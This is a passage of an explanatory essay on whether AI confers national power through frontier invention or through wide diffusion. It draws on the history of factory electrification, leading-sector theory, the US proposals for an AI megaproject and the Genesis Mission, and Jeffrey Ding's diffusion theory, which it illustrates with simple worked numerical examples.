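# Technology Diffusion and the AI Race: Does National Power Come from Inventing AI or from Spreading It?

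## What the dispute is about and the ideas it rests on

Scholars and governments disagree about how a new technology makes a country powerful. Some think power goes to the country that invents the technology and keeps its lead in developing it, while others think it goes to the country that uses the technology most widely, wherever it was invented. The debate comes from economic history and the study of international relations, and it predates AI. AI has made it a policy question, above all in the United States and China, because the chips, engineers and money used to build the most advanced systems can't also be used to help ordinary organisations adopt them.

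Suppose two governments have the same sum to spend on AI. The first spends nearly all of it on a single leading model, paying for the data centres, chips, power supply and the small number of researchers who know how to train such a system. The second buys or downloads models that are good but not the best, and spends its money on getting firms, hospitals and factories to work with them. That means training engineers, putting records in order and paying for the disruption while people change how they work. Which country will be stronger in twenty years, the one that has had the better AI throughout or the one that has had more of its economy running on AI? Real governments don't face so sharp a choice, but each has to decide where to spend additional money.

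In an interview in *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), published by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding said that Washington and Beijing were both too preoccupied with breakthroughs and thought too little about how a wide range of industries could use them. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, separates three races: one for the most advanced capabilities, one to spread AI at home and one to spread it abroad. Talk of a single "AI race" obscures these differences, because a country could win any one of the three and lose the other two.

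### Innovation, diffusion and general-purpose technologies

In this debate, innovation means producing something new to the world. Diffusion means the spread of a technology through a population of users after its introduction, and usually refers to spread within one country. A country with high innovation capacity produces many new technologies, while one with high diffusion capacity adopts new technologies widely, including those invented abroad. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg remarked in 1976 that inventions generally spread slowly, though some spread far faster than others.

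The most advanced innovation in AI is building frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and said the United States had roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) points out that a user who runs a model locally needs no connection to the company that made it, so the company finds it harder to earn money from the model. Open-weight models make the strategy of the second government in the example cheap, because it can start from someone else's invention, at least for as long as others keep releasing such models.

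How much diffusion matters depends on the technology. A new vaccine may save millions of lives, but a steel mill has no use for it. The dispute is about general-purpose technologies, a term that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in 1995 by three marks. Such a technology is pervasive: most sectors of the economy can use it. It keeps improving over a long period. And it prompts further invention among its users, who devise products and methods that would not have been possible or worthwhile without it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the OpenAI models of that name.)

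The discussion below relies most on the third mark, which is also the hardest to observe early on. It is somewhat uncertain how firm the category of general-purpose technologies is. Other economists have drawn up lists that run from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept was getting out of hand, since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of Ding's main book, raise the more practical objection that if nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose ones, a theory built on them explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding's case about AI therefore depends on AI being a general-purpose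 technology, which both sides of the present dispute generally assume.

Economists look for the effect of such technologies in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is what remains of the growth in output after subtracting the growth in inputs:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − *s* × growth of capital − (1 − *s*) × growth of labour

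Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often around 0.3. If output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 2 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, the extra inputs account for 1.3 percentage points of the growth and total factor productivity for the other 1.7. This remainder is the usual measure of technical progress, but it is a loose one because it also includes better management, better layout and anything else that lets people get more from the same hours and machines. That looseness is partly an advantage here, since using a technology well consists largely of such things.

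### Why growth comes long after invention: the factory motor

A country that invents or buys a general-purpose technology does not grow faster the next year. Economists most often cite the electrification of American factories as an example. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) dates the electrical generator, or dynamo, to 1871. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers were probably using it to drive machinery a year later, but it had no clear effect on productivity until the 1920s.

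Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed what happened in between from the reports of engineers and factory owners. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. When a main shaft or the engine broke, work stopped in a room or even the entire factory.

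The first factories to electrify took out the steam engine, put in a large motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The owners of such mills got cleaner or more convenient power but saved little money. Energy for the machines was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even cutting the coal bill by a quarter reduced total costs by less than 1 per cent.

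During the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. One workshop could run while the next stood idle, and architects could add wings at right angles to the main building. The larger change was to remove the shafts and put a motor on every machine. This often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group. But managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, cranes could travel through the space where belts had been, buildings could be lighter, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories using electric drive often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

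Engineers could see the gains in 1901, but the new layout did not spread widely until the 1920s, mainly because owners had no reason to scrap old plants that still worked, according to David and Wright. Owners adopted the layout when they built new factories, and they built many in the favourable investment climate of the 1920s. Cheap electricity from large power stations also became available only after about 1914. Machine design was another obstacle. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to individual motors. Engineers also continued to disagree about the best arrangement. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney of General Electric thought it difficult to choose between group and individual motors without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions.

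The table sets the spread of electric motors in American manufacturing beside two measures of productivity, using the figures that Devine gives.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
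| 1929 | about 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

For the first twenty years, output per hour rose slowly while output per unit of capital fell. Between 1909 and 1919 manufacturers raised output by 41 per cent but used 25 per cent more hours and 71 per cent more capital. With *s* at 0.3, the added inputs account for nearly all of the increase. Between 1919 and 1929 output rose by 64 per cent while hours fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than one per cent a year for some three decades and by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if the cause was common to all of them.

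They also had a changing labour market in common, and David and Wright attribute the surge to that and electrification together. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the First World War, and Congress then closed it off by law. By David and Wright's figures, industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and kept their workers longer, which suited electrified plants because disruptions there were costly.

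The delay is not always fifty years, and its length seems to depend on how much users have to rebuild before the technology pays. Devine notes that American manufacturers had earlier switched from water power to steam without redesigning their factories nearly as much. Computers followed a similar course to electricity, but a shorter one. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the productivity boom came in the 1990s. Ding suggested in the Stanford HAI interview that, if AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, its effect on national productivity might not appear until the 2050s, four decades after the advances of the 2010s. On that timetable, the twenty years allowed to the two governments are too short to settle the matter. Electricity still drove less than a twentieth of American factory machinery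 in 1899, nearly thirty years after the dynamo.

### From technology to national power

A great power is a state with enough economic and military strength to shape events well beyond its own region. Political scientists call it a power transition when one great power overtakes another. The term comes from A. F. K. Organski, who used it in a 1958 theory about the causes of war. In the dispute over technology, the term refers more narrowly to one country replacing another as the economic leader.

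The argument for caring about economic leadership comes largely from the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Kennedy argued that new techniques and ways of organising work benefit some societies more than others, so their economies grow at different rates. Over decades, these differences shift relative wealth. The richer state can pay for larger forces and outlast its rivals in a long war, and its political influence grows with its strength. Kennedy traced such shifts using estimates of shares in world manufacturing. Britain's share rose from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent in 1880, while China's fell from 32.8 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

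*Why the Superpowers Could Both Decline*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times review, summed up the theme of Kennedy's book as the claim that economic and technological developments determine military power. Kennedy was somewhat more careful. *Understretch*, a chapter on the limits of economic power, quotes his warning against "the trap of crude economic determinism" and his list of other things that matter, including geography, morale, alliances and individual folly. Economic and technological developments tend to shape military power over long periods, but they are a poor guide to who wins a particular war.

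The dispute about invention and diffusion concerns the first link of this chain, from technical change to differences in growth. Both sides can accept the later links and still disagree about which countries a new technology will enrich. Ding's argument is limited to this first link. In a podcast interview that ECIPE (2025) published, Ding said that the book was not a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. Its question is narrower: if technology drove Britain's rise, how did it do so? Some arguments for an AI race leave out the growth link. In these arguments, the most advanced AI would give its owner military or political superiority directly, without decades of faster growth first, so economic history is less useful for judging them.

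According to leading-sector theory, countries rise through what the political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, called a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In Ding's diffusion theory, they rise by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries. Advocates of an AI megaproject want the state to concentrate its resources on reaching the most advanced AI first, because they believe a lead there could decide the contest. The economist Jason Furman, in Sweet (2026), *Who’ll win AI race?*, thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas. Some researchers expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while others expect transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, to avoid such delays. Some scholars consider China much better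 at inventing technologies than at spreading them, while others believe it is already ahead in putting AI to use.

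## The case for racing to the frontier and for a national AI megaproject

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, economists and political scientists developed theories of how inventing things first might make a country powerful, mostly by studying industries such as cotton, railways and cars. Since 2020, American commissions and writers have applied similar reasoning to AI. Some want an AI megaproject on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

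### Monopoly profits and the product cycle

In 1966 the economist Raymond Vernon described how production of a new American product typically moved abroad, a sequence economists call the product cycle. The makers started at home, even if wages were lower abroad, because they kept changing the design and needed to stay close to customers and suppliers. They could charge a high price because nobody else sold anything like it. Once the design settled, they exported the product and then opened factories in other rich countries. Eventually the product became so standard that almost anyone could make it. Production then moved to wherever labour was cheap, and Americans began importing it.

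Vernon wanted to explain trade and foreign investment. The economic historian Walt Rostow had already written about national growth, arguing in 1960 that a few fast-growing "leading sectors" pull the rest of an economy along. These sectors buy from suppliers, lower costs for customers and draw people and services to the places they operate. Rostow gave this role to cotton textiles in Britain and to railways in the United States, France and Germany. The political scientist Robert Gilpin later applied both ideas to great powers. He argued that the country where new industries begin earns monopoly profits and grows strong, then declines as its rivals acquire the same techniques. A 1996 book by George Modelski and William Thompson took the argument furthest back in time, matching each leading power since Portugal, with its trades in gold and pepper, to bursts of growth in a few commercial or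 industrial sectors.

Together these writers give leading-sector theory a fairly definite mechanism. Firms in one country make a breakthrough that rivals can't match, so they sell at well above cost, at home and abroad. The profits pay for more research, and as the industry grows, so do its suppliers. The national economy grows faster than its rivals, and military power follows wealth, as Paul Kennedy described. Meanwhile foreign firms copy the product, hire away engineers or buy the machinery. Prices fall towards cost and the extra profit disappears. By then the leading country needs another new industry to keep its position.

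The size of the gain depends partly on how long the lead lasts. Suppose only one country's firms can make a machine that costs $60 to build and sells for $100, and foreigners buy a million a year. The country earns $40 million a year above cost. If imitators need ten years to catch up, the total is $400 million, and if they need one year, it is $40 million. Dan Wang put the American lead in AI at under a year, which by this reasoning leaves little time to profit from any single model. A laboratory that renews its lead every few months can still charge extra for the best model, but only to customers who need the best.

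Leading-sector theorists also consider diffusion. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications*, which adopts Modelski and Thompson's approach, describes innovations as "spatially and temporally concentrated in one state" at first. The new techniques then spread through the pioneering economy and later to other advanced economies able to adopt them. The theory thus assumes that the inventing country will also be the first to use its invention widely, which Jeffrey Ding disputes. Vernon came to doubt the product cycle on other grounds. In 1979 he wrote that it explained less than it once had, because large companies could by then launch a product in many countries at once and incomes in Europe and Japan had nearly caught up with American ones.

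### From a national effort to a Manhattan Project

In the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt urged Americans to "mobilize a national effort" because they thought China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within ten years. Most of their evidence concerned the use of technology. For instance, Chinese consumers made $19 trillion of mobile payments in 2018, when the American total had yet to reach $1 trillion, though mobile payments are a loose measure of AI at best. Allison and Schmidt also thought that a decade of implementation would favour China, which had more data and more people to prepare it, while a decade of breakthroughs would favour the United States, which could recruit talent from the whole world. Because they warned mostly about losing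 the race to apply AI, their paper only partly supports later proposals for a crash programme at the frontier.

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body created by Congress. The NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* called America "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and demanded action by the whole nation. The commissioners wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). They also proposed creating a White House technology council led by the vice president, founding an academy to train digital specialists for government, and raising non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. They wanted to move quickly because they believed China could take the lead within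 a decade.

This was a broad programme, and the commissioners themselves rejected the comparison with a single great project. They wrote in the NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon" and that AI was "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity", apparently because they thought it broader still. In the report's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they expected world leadership to go to the nation with the "most resilient and productive economic base", a view Ding could agree with.

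In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. In one essay, *The Project*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of developing such AI sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, because the laboratories might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

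Aschenbrenner presented all this as a forecast and wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", although he also called the project "the only sane one" among the options. He thought that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He wanted speed partly for safety, because a country with a two-year lead could pause for some months to check whether its systems were under control, which a country only two months ahead would not dare to do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, made a stronger claim about spying, describing all the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had agents or access inside them.

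In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the idea the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Companies would do the building, and Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. The secretary of defense would give parts of the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before any others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

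Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that alarmed financial markets. In Project Syndicate, Ferguson called for a "public-private strategic mobilization on the scale of the Manhattan Project" to keep democratic countries well ahead. He blamed their loss of ground on Western policy and on the AI industry's own "arrogance, shortsightedness, and greed". Ferguson and the USCC both invoked the Manhattan Project, but they disagreed about how much to trust the companies.

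Schmidt did not follow them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he and two co-authors argued that an American rush to build superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it. The three wanted countries to stay competitive by other means, including domestic supply chains for AI chips and drones.

### Lasting wealth and decisive advantage

The USCC wrote in its report that the country leading in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor" and "reap economic benefits far ...". Many advocates of a race move between these two claims without noticing, though each rests on different evidence and either could be true without the other.

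The economic claim is that the first mover earns lasting gains, possibly from monopoly profit or from customers who find it hard to leave. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying in 2025, "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world." If foreign companies build their products on American models and cloud services, switching to another supplier later could cost them a lot. The article is sceptical of the race, noting that innovations spread quickly through the AI industry and that America's allies would never simply switch to Chinese suppliers, even for better AI. If so, gaining or losing the lead would shift fewer customers than Lehane's remark implies.

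Aschenbrenner makes a much stronger economic claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thinks that once AI can do scientific work and robots can do physical work, growth might reach tens of per cent a year, and within a decade the leaders' economies would be far larger than the others. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 per cent a year for ten years while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first ends up about ten times as large. But if the second makes the same leap a year late, growing by 3 per cent for one year and by 30 per cent for nine, the leader ends up only about 26 per cent larger. A delay of two years makes the gap 59 per cent. Those are big differences, but two countries that far apart can still be rivals. An early start produces the tenfold gap only if something prevents the follower from making the same leap, such as secrecy, a shortage of chips (the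 aim of American export controls) or force.

Proponents of racing argue that the first mover would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do research would speed up the invention of weapons and better AI until a military made decades of progress in a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead could mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was some 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were fast.

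The comparison supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than it appears to. The coalition won with guided bombs and night sights because its forces had bought them in quantity and trained people to use them, which takes time and is itself a kind of diffusion. Aschenbrenner anticipates part of this objection, suggesting that the first superintelligent systems might be enough "even before being broadly deployed", for instance by hacking and disabling an enemy's forces. He also concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

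A government that accepts only the economic claim has to compare a megaproject with other uses of the money, such as helping firms adopt AI, and can expect the country to survive coming second. If it also accepts the strategic claim, it has to treat coming second as possibly fatal, and the spread of AI through hospitals and factories hardly matters in the short run. The proposals for an AI Manhattan Project draw most of their urgency from the strategic claim, which leading-sector theory cannot establish.

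### The China that these arguments describe

The case for racing assumes that China is racing too. In their Belfer Center essay, Allison and Schmidt date China's entry into the race to 2016, when a program built by the AI company DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. President Xi Jinping then set targets for 2020 and 2025 and named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as national champions. Allison and Schmidt called the result a "whole-of-nation campaign". The NSCAI's commissioners, quoted in NTD's *US Urged to Boost AI Weapons to Counter China's Rise*, described China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win the technology competition". The USCC wrote of "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models", implying with "ostensibly" that China's private laboratories really work for the state.

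Aschenbrenner was more careful. In 2024 he wrote of what would follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", without claiming that Beijing had already mobilised. He expected China to build more than the United States and to steal what it could not invent. The largest AI data centres need enormous amounts of power, and he pointed out that China had added roughly as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States had in total.

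These sources make a good case that the Chinese state wants to lead in AI and funds the effort, but they show much less clearly that it directs its laboratories towards AGI. Allison and Schmidt reported that Xi wanted entrepreneurial companies to lead the work. The state help they described consisted of subsidies, protection in the home market and government data, and much of it went to applications such as facial recognition, where the four leading firms got access to the photographs of 1.4 billion citizens. DeepSeek, whose model prompted Ferguson's appeal, was not one of the five champions and grew out of a hedge fund. The USCC counted "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's difficulties. If Beijing directs its laboratories less than advocates of the race suppose, the case for matching a Chinese megaproject is weaker, and an American one could prompt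 China to start its own.

### What Washington has adopted

When the USCC made its recommendation, Washington had a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China", according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. "America is the country that started the AI race," Trump said at the launch, promising that it would win. The plan contains more than 90 measures, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It promises lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres and power supply, and exports of American AI to friendly countries. It also says that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, is holding the country back more than any lack of models. But the plan leaves the building of frontier models to competing companies, which mostly fund the work themselves. In January 2025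 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a private venture on the scale of a megaproject, at the White House and said they intended to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years.

The Genesis Mission sounds more like what the USCC wanted. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Its purpose, however, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). To do this, the Department of Energy is connecting supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to AI systems. In July 2026 the administration announced that over 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, as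 set out in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The tasks range from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to the design of nuclear weapon components.

Some of these projects will train specialised models, but for general ones the mission relies partly on industry. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had pledged more than $800 million in support, including computing time and access to foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. Genesis therefore spreads AI through science more than it pushes the frontier of AI. It also divides its money widely. The first 278 projects shared a pot of about $293 million, or roughly $1 million each if the department spent it all on them. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, "had one goal, not 26", according to *Picking the Right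 Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

The language used for the Genesis Mission has since moved closer to that of the AI race. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced awards that brought the total to 297 projects, and described their field as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The money still went to research teams and training. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, lists $159 million for larger projects, $96 million for researchers early in their careers and a new graduate fellowship. Some of this may come at the expense of other science, although Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission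 Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. AIP reported that Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the mission but warned that it would suffer from the administration's cuts to the department, including a proposed 7 per cent cut to its Office of Science.

Neither the Action Plan nor Genesis is the kind of AI megaproject that Aschenbrenner or the USCC had in mind. Genesis's $5 billion is 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion, and Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide several trillion. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of May 2026, found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, for such a project. His dates run to 2028, so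 the political predictions could still come true.

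## The case that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Leading-sector theory works only if the inventing country can keep its invention to itself for a time. Jeffrey Ding doubts that any country can do this with a technology as widely useful as electricity. "How do you keep such a foundational technology locked up?" he asked in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Once rivals have the technology, being first gives a country little advantage, and countries differ mainly in how much of their economy they reorganize around it.

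### How the two theories differ

In Ding's account, a general-purpose technology appears in one country or several, and knowledge of it soon crosses borders. Firms in each industry then have to work out what to change in order to use it, as factory owners did when they took their machines out of rows. Countries with more people who can do this work convert their industries faster. The fastest country's total factor productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades, until that country leads the world economy and can turn its wealth into armies and influence. In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, Ding said that the AI industry doesn't matter unless it gets other industries, such as construction and education, to change how they work.

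According to Ding, the two theories differ on when a technology has its impact, which phase gives a country its advantage, how broad the resulting growth is, and which institutions help most.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the main impact comes | Early, while the new industry is growing fast | Decades later, once users have reorganised |
| Which phase gives the advantage | Innovation | Diffusion |
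| How broadly growth spreads | Through one or a few new industries | Through most of the economy |
| Institutions that help most | Elite research centres, top scientists, protection of secrets | Schools, universities and professional bodies that train many engineers |

A technology that dozens of industries can use takes a long time to raise productivity, because each industry has to adapt it. It also leaves so much still to invent that one country can hardly monopolize all the inventions. It is fairly easy to check afterwards whether growth was broad. If a leading sector drove it, productivity should have risen mostly in that sector, whereas a general-purpose technology should speed up growth in most industries, as David and Wright found for American manufacturing in the 1920s.

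By this standard, Ding does not count electric vehicles as a general-purpose technology, however much they change transport. He said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that advances in AI are changing the electric vehicle industry, for instance by predicting when a car will need maintenance, but that better electric cars do little for AI. In Drezner and colleagues, Ding responds to the objection that nobody can recognise general-purpose technologies beforehand by saying that researchers have made a start. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many classes of patents use the vocabulary of a given technology. This gives a rough early indication, though a patent shows only that somebody expects a use.

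Diffusion is harder to measure than invention. Ding suggests measuring the time from when about 1 per cent of an early-adopting industry uses the technology to when the median industry reaches 50 per cent. The result depends on what counts as use. Ding told ECIPE that one employee playing with ChatGPT should not count, and neither should a Chinese hospital that announces it has "integrated DeepSeek" as a publicity stunt. A government that rewards adoption will probably receive inflated reports of it. The historian Victor Seow, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, asks whose metrics should decide.

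### A late starter that overtakes

A simple example shows how a country can start late and still come out ahead. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, and a new technology makes every sector that adopts it 20 per cent more productive. Country A invents the technology, starts using it in year 0 and converts another 1 per cent of its economy each year. Country B gets the technology in year 5 but converts 3 per cent a year. For each country:

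gain in productivity = share of the economy converted × 20 per cent

After *t* years, A has converted *t* per cent of its economy and B has converted 3 × (*t* − 5) per cent, so B passes A after 7.5 years. By year 20, A has converted 20 per cent of its economy and raised its output by 4 per cent, while B has converted 45 per cent and raised its output by 9 per cent. Because B starts behind, its total extra output since the start catches up with A's only just before year 12.

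The result depends above all on whether B can obtain the technology. If A could keep it secret or block its export for more than about 13 years, A would still be ahead in year 20, even if B converted three times as fast.

The example also assumes that the gain is fixed and is the same in every sector and in both countries. If A always had a better version, which raised productivity by 45 per cent in each sector that adopted it, while B's version still gave 20 per cent, the two countries would be level in year 20, at 9 per cent each. Someone who believes that the best AI models are worth far more than the second best could therefore accept Ding's whole argument about diffusion and still want to race to the frontier. Assuming equal gains also overstates B's advantage, because the sectors that adopt first are often those with the most to gain, so B's extra speed would probably bring it less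 than three times the benefit.

Three other simplifications matter less. Both countries convert at a steady pace, whereas real technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Converting costs nothing, but in reality American manufacturers of the 1910s spent heavily on new capital before their productivity rose. A also earns nothing from B. If A charged B for the technology, as leading-sector theorists would expect, it would need to collect more than a quarter of B's gain in year 20 to match B.

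B's lead from speed alone would also be temporary. B finishes converting its economy soon after year 38 and A finishes in year 100, when both have gained 20 per cent. But the six decades in between are plenty of time for a power transition.

### Skill infrastructure and the ordinary engineer

The example does not explain why B is three times as fast. Ding's main explanation is skill infrastructure, meaning the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. Without such people, having the technology and the raw materials is not enough. *Engineering Growth* (Valencia Caicedo and Maloney, 2020) opens with the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie's taunt to the owners of a steel company in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1900: "You have all the elements, but you cannot make steel."

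A hospital that wants an AI model to help read scans needs people to connect the model to its records, test it on its own patients, perhaps train it further on local scans, and notice when it starts to go wrong. This work takes competence more than brilliance, and thousands of hospitals need people to do it at about the same time. A country with a hundred of the world's best AI researchers and few engineers who can do this work could build the model but would be slow to use it. Ding told Schneider and Hauser that he wants more "average AI engineers", people who can take an existing model and fit it to a particular industry.

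Spreading a technology takes common training as well as a large number of engineers. If every engineer learned the technology differently on the job, employers could not tell what a recruit knew, and a good solution in one factory might never reach others. Common courses, textbooks and technical standards let engineers carry methods from one industry to another. Ding observes that each general-purpose technology has more or less required a new engineering discipline: mechanical engineering for mechanisation, electrical engineering for electrification and computer science for computers.

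Universities and firms also need to talk to each other. The makers of a general-purpose technology don't know which improvements their customers need most, and customers put off rebuilding until the technology suits them, so each side can wait for the other. Ding argues in China Leadership Monitor that training institutions also help by passing information between the two sides. He measures such links partly by counting AI papers with at least one author from a company and one from a university.

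Leading-sector theory implies that a government should spend the same education budget on a few outstanding departments and their best students. The two policies overlap, since ordinary engineers need trained teachers, but they conflict when a country must choose between one more elite laboratory and twenty more adequate engineering courses.

Ding is less clear about what good skill infrastructure looks like. Its form has changed with each technology, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object in Drezner and colleagues that he identifies the arrangements that worked by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify what makes an arrangement effective, but replies that these arrangements have always served to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. This reply is weak because, if skill infrastructure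 means whatever spread the knowledge, every country that adopted a technology widely will turn out to have had it. A fair test needs something researchers can count in advance, such as engineering graduates or accredited courses.

Skills don't explain everything either. Ding acknowledges that firms have to reorganise and that established interests may resist, which is why some people think latecomers have an advantage. He concentrates on skills partly because he can compare them across industries, which doesn't show that they matter most. In his reply to the reviewers, he also notes that a policy that helps a technology spread benefits many people a little, while a policy for one leading industry concentrates the benefits in a small group. Governments may therefore neglect diffusion even if his theory is right.

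Teddy Collins, a former DeepMind employee who co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, raised the more basic objection that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a few people at a few companies might turn the latest technology into products that reach nearly everyone. A hospital that can buy finished software that reads scans needs few engineers of its own. Ding conceded that his forecasts of several decades might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world", but said that researchers had so far found only a slight fall in diffusion times. The importance of skill infrastructure for AI therefore depends on how much each user still has to adapt the technology.

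### Evidence from countries and counties

Power transitions are rare, so economists' work on larger samples usefully supplements Ding's history. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) followed 25 technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, in a sample of 139 countries. They distinguished the adoption lag, the delay before a technology arrives in a country, from the intensity of use, roughly how much the country uses the technology once it arrives, adjusted for income. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

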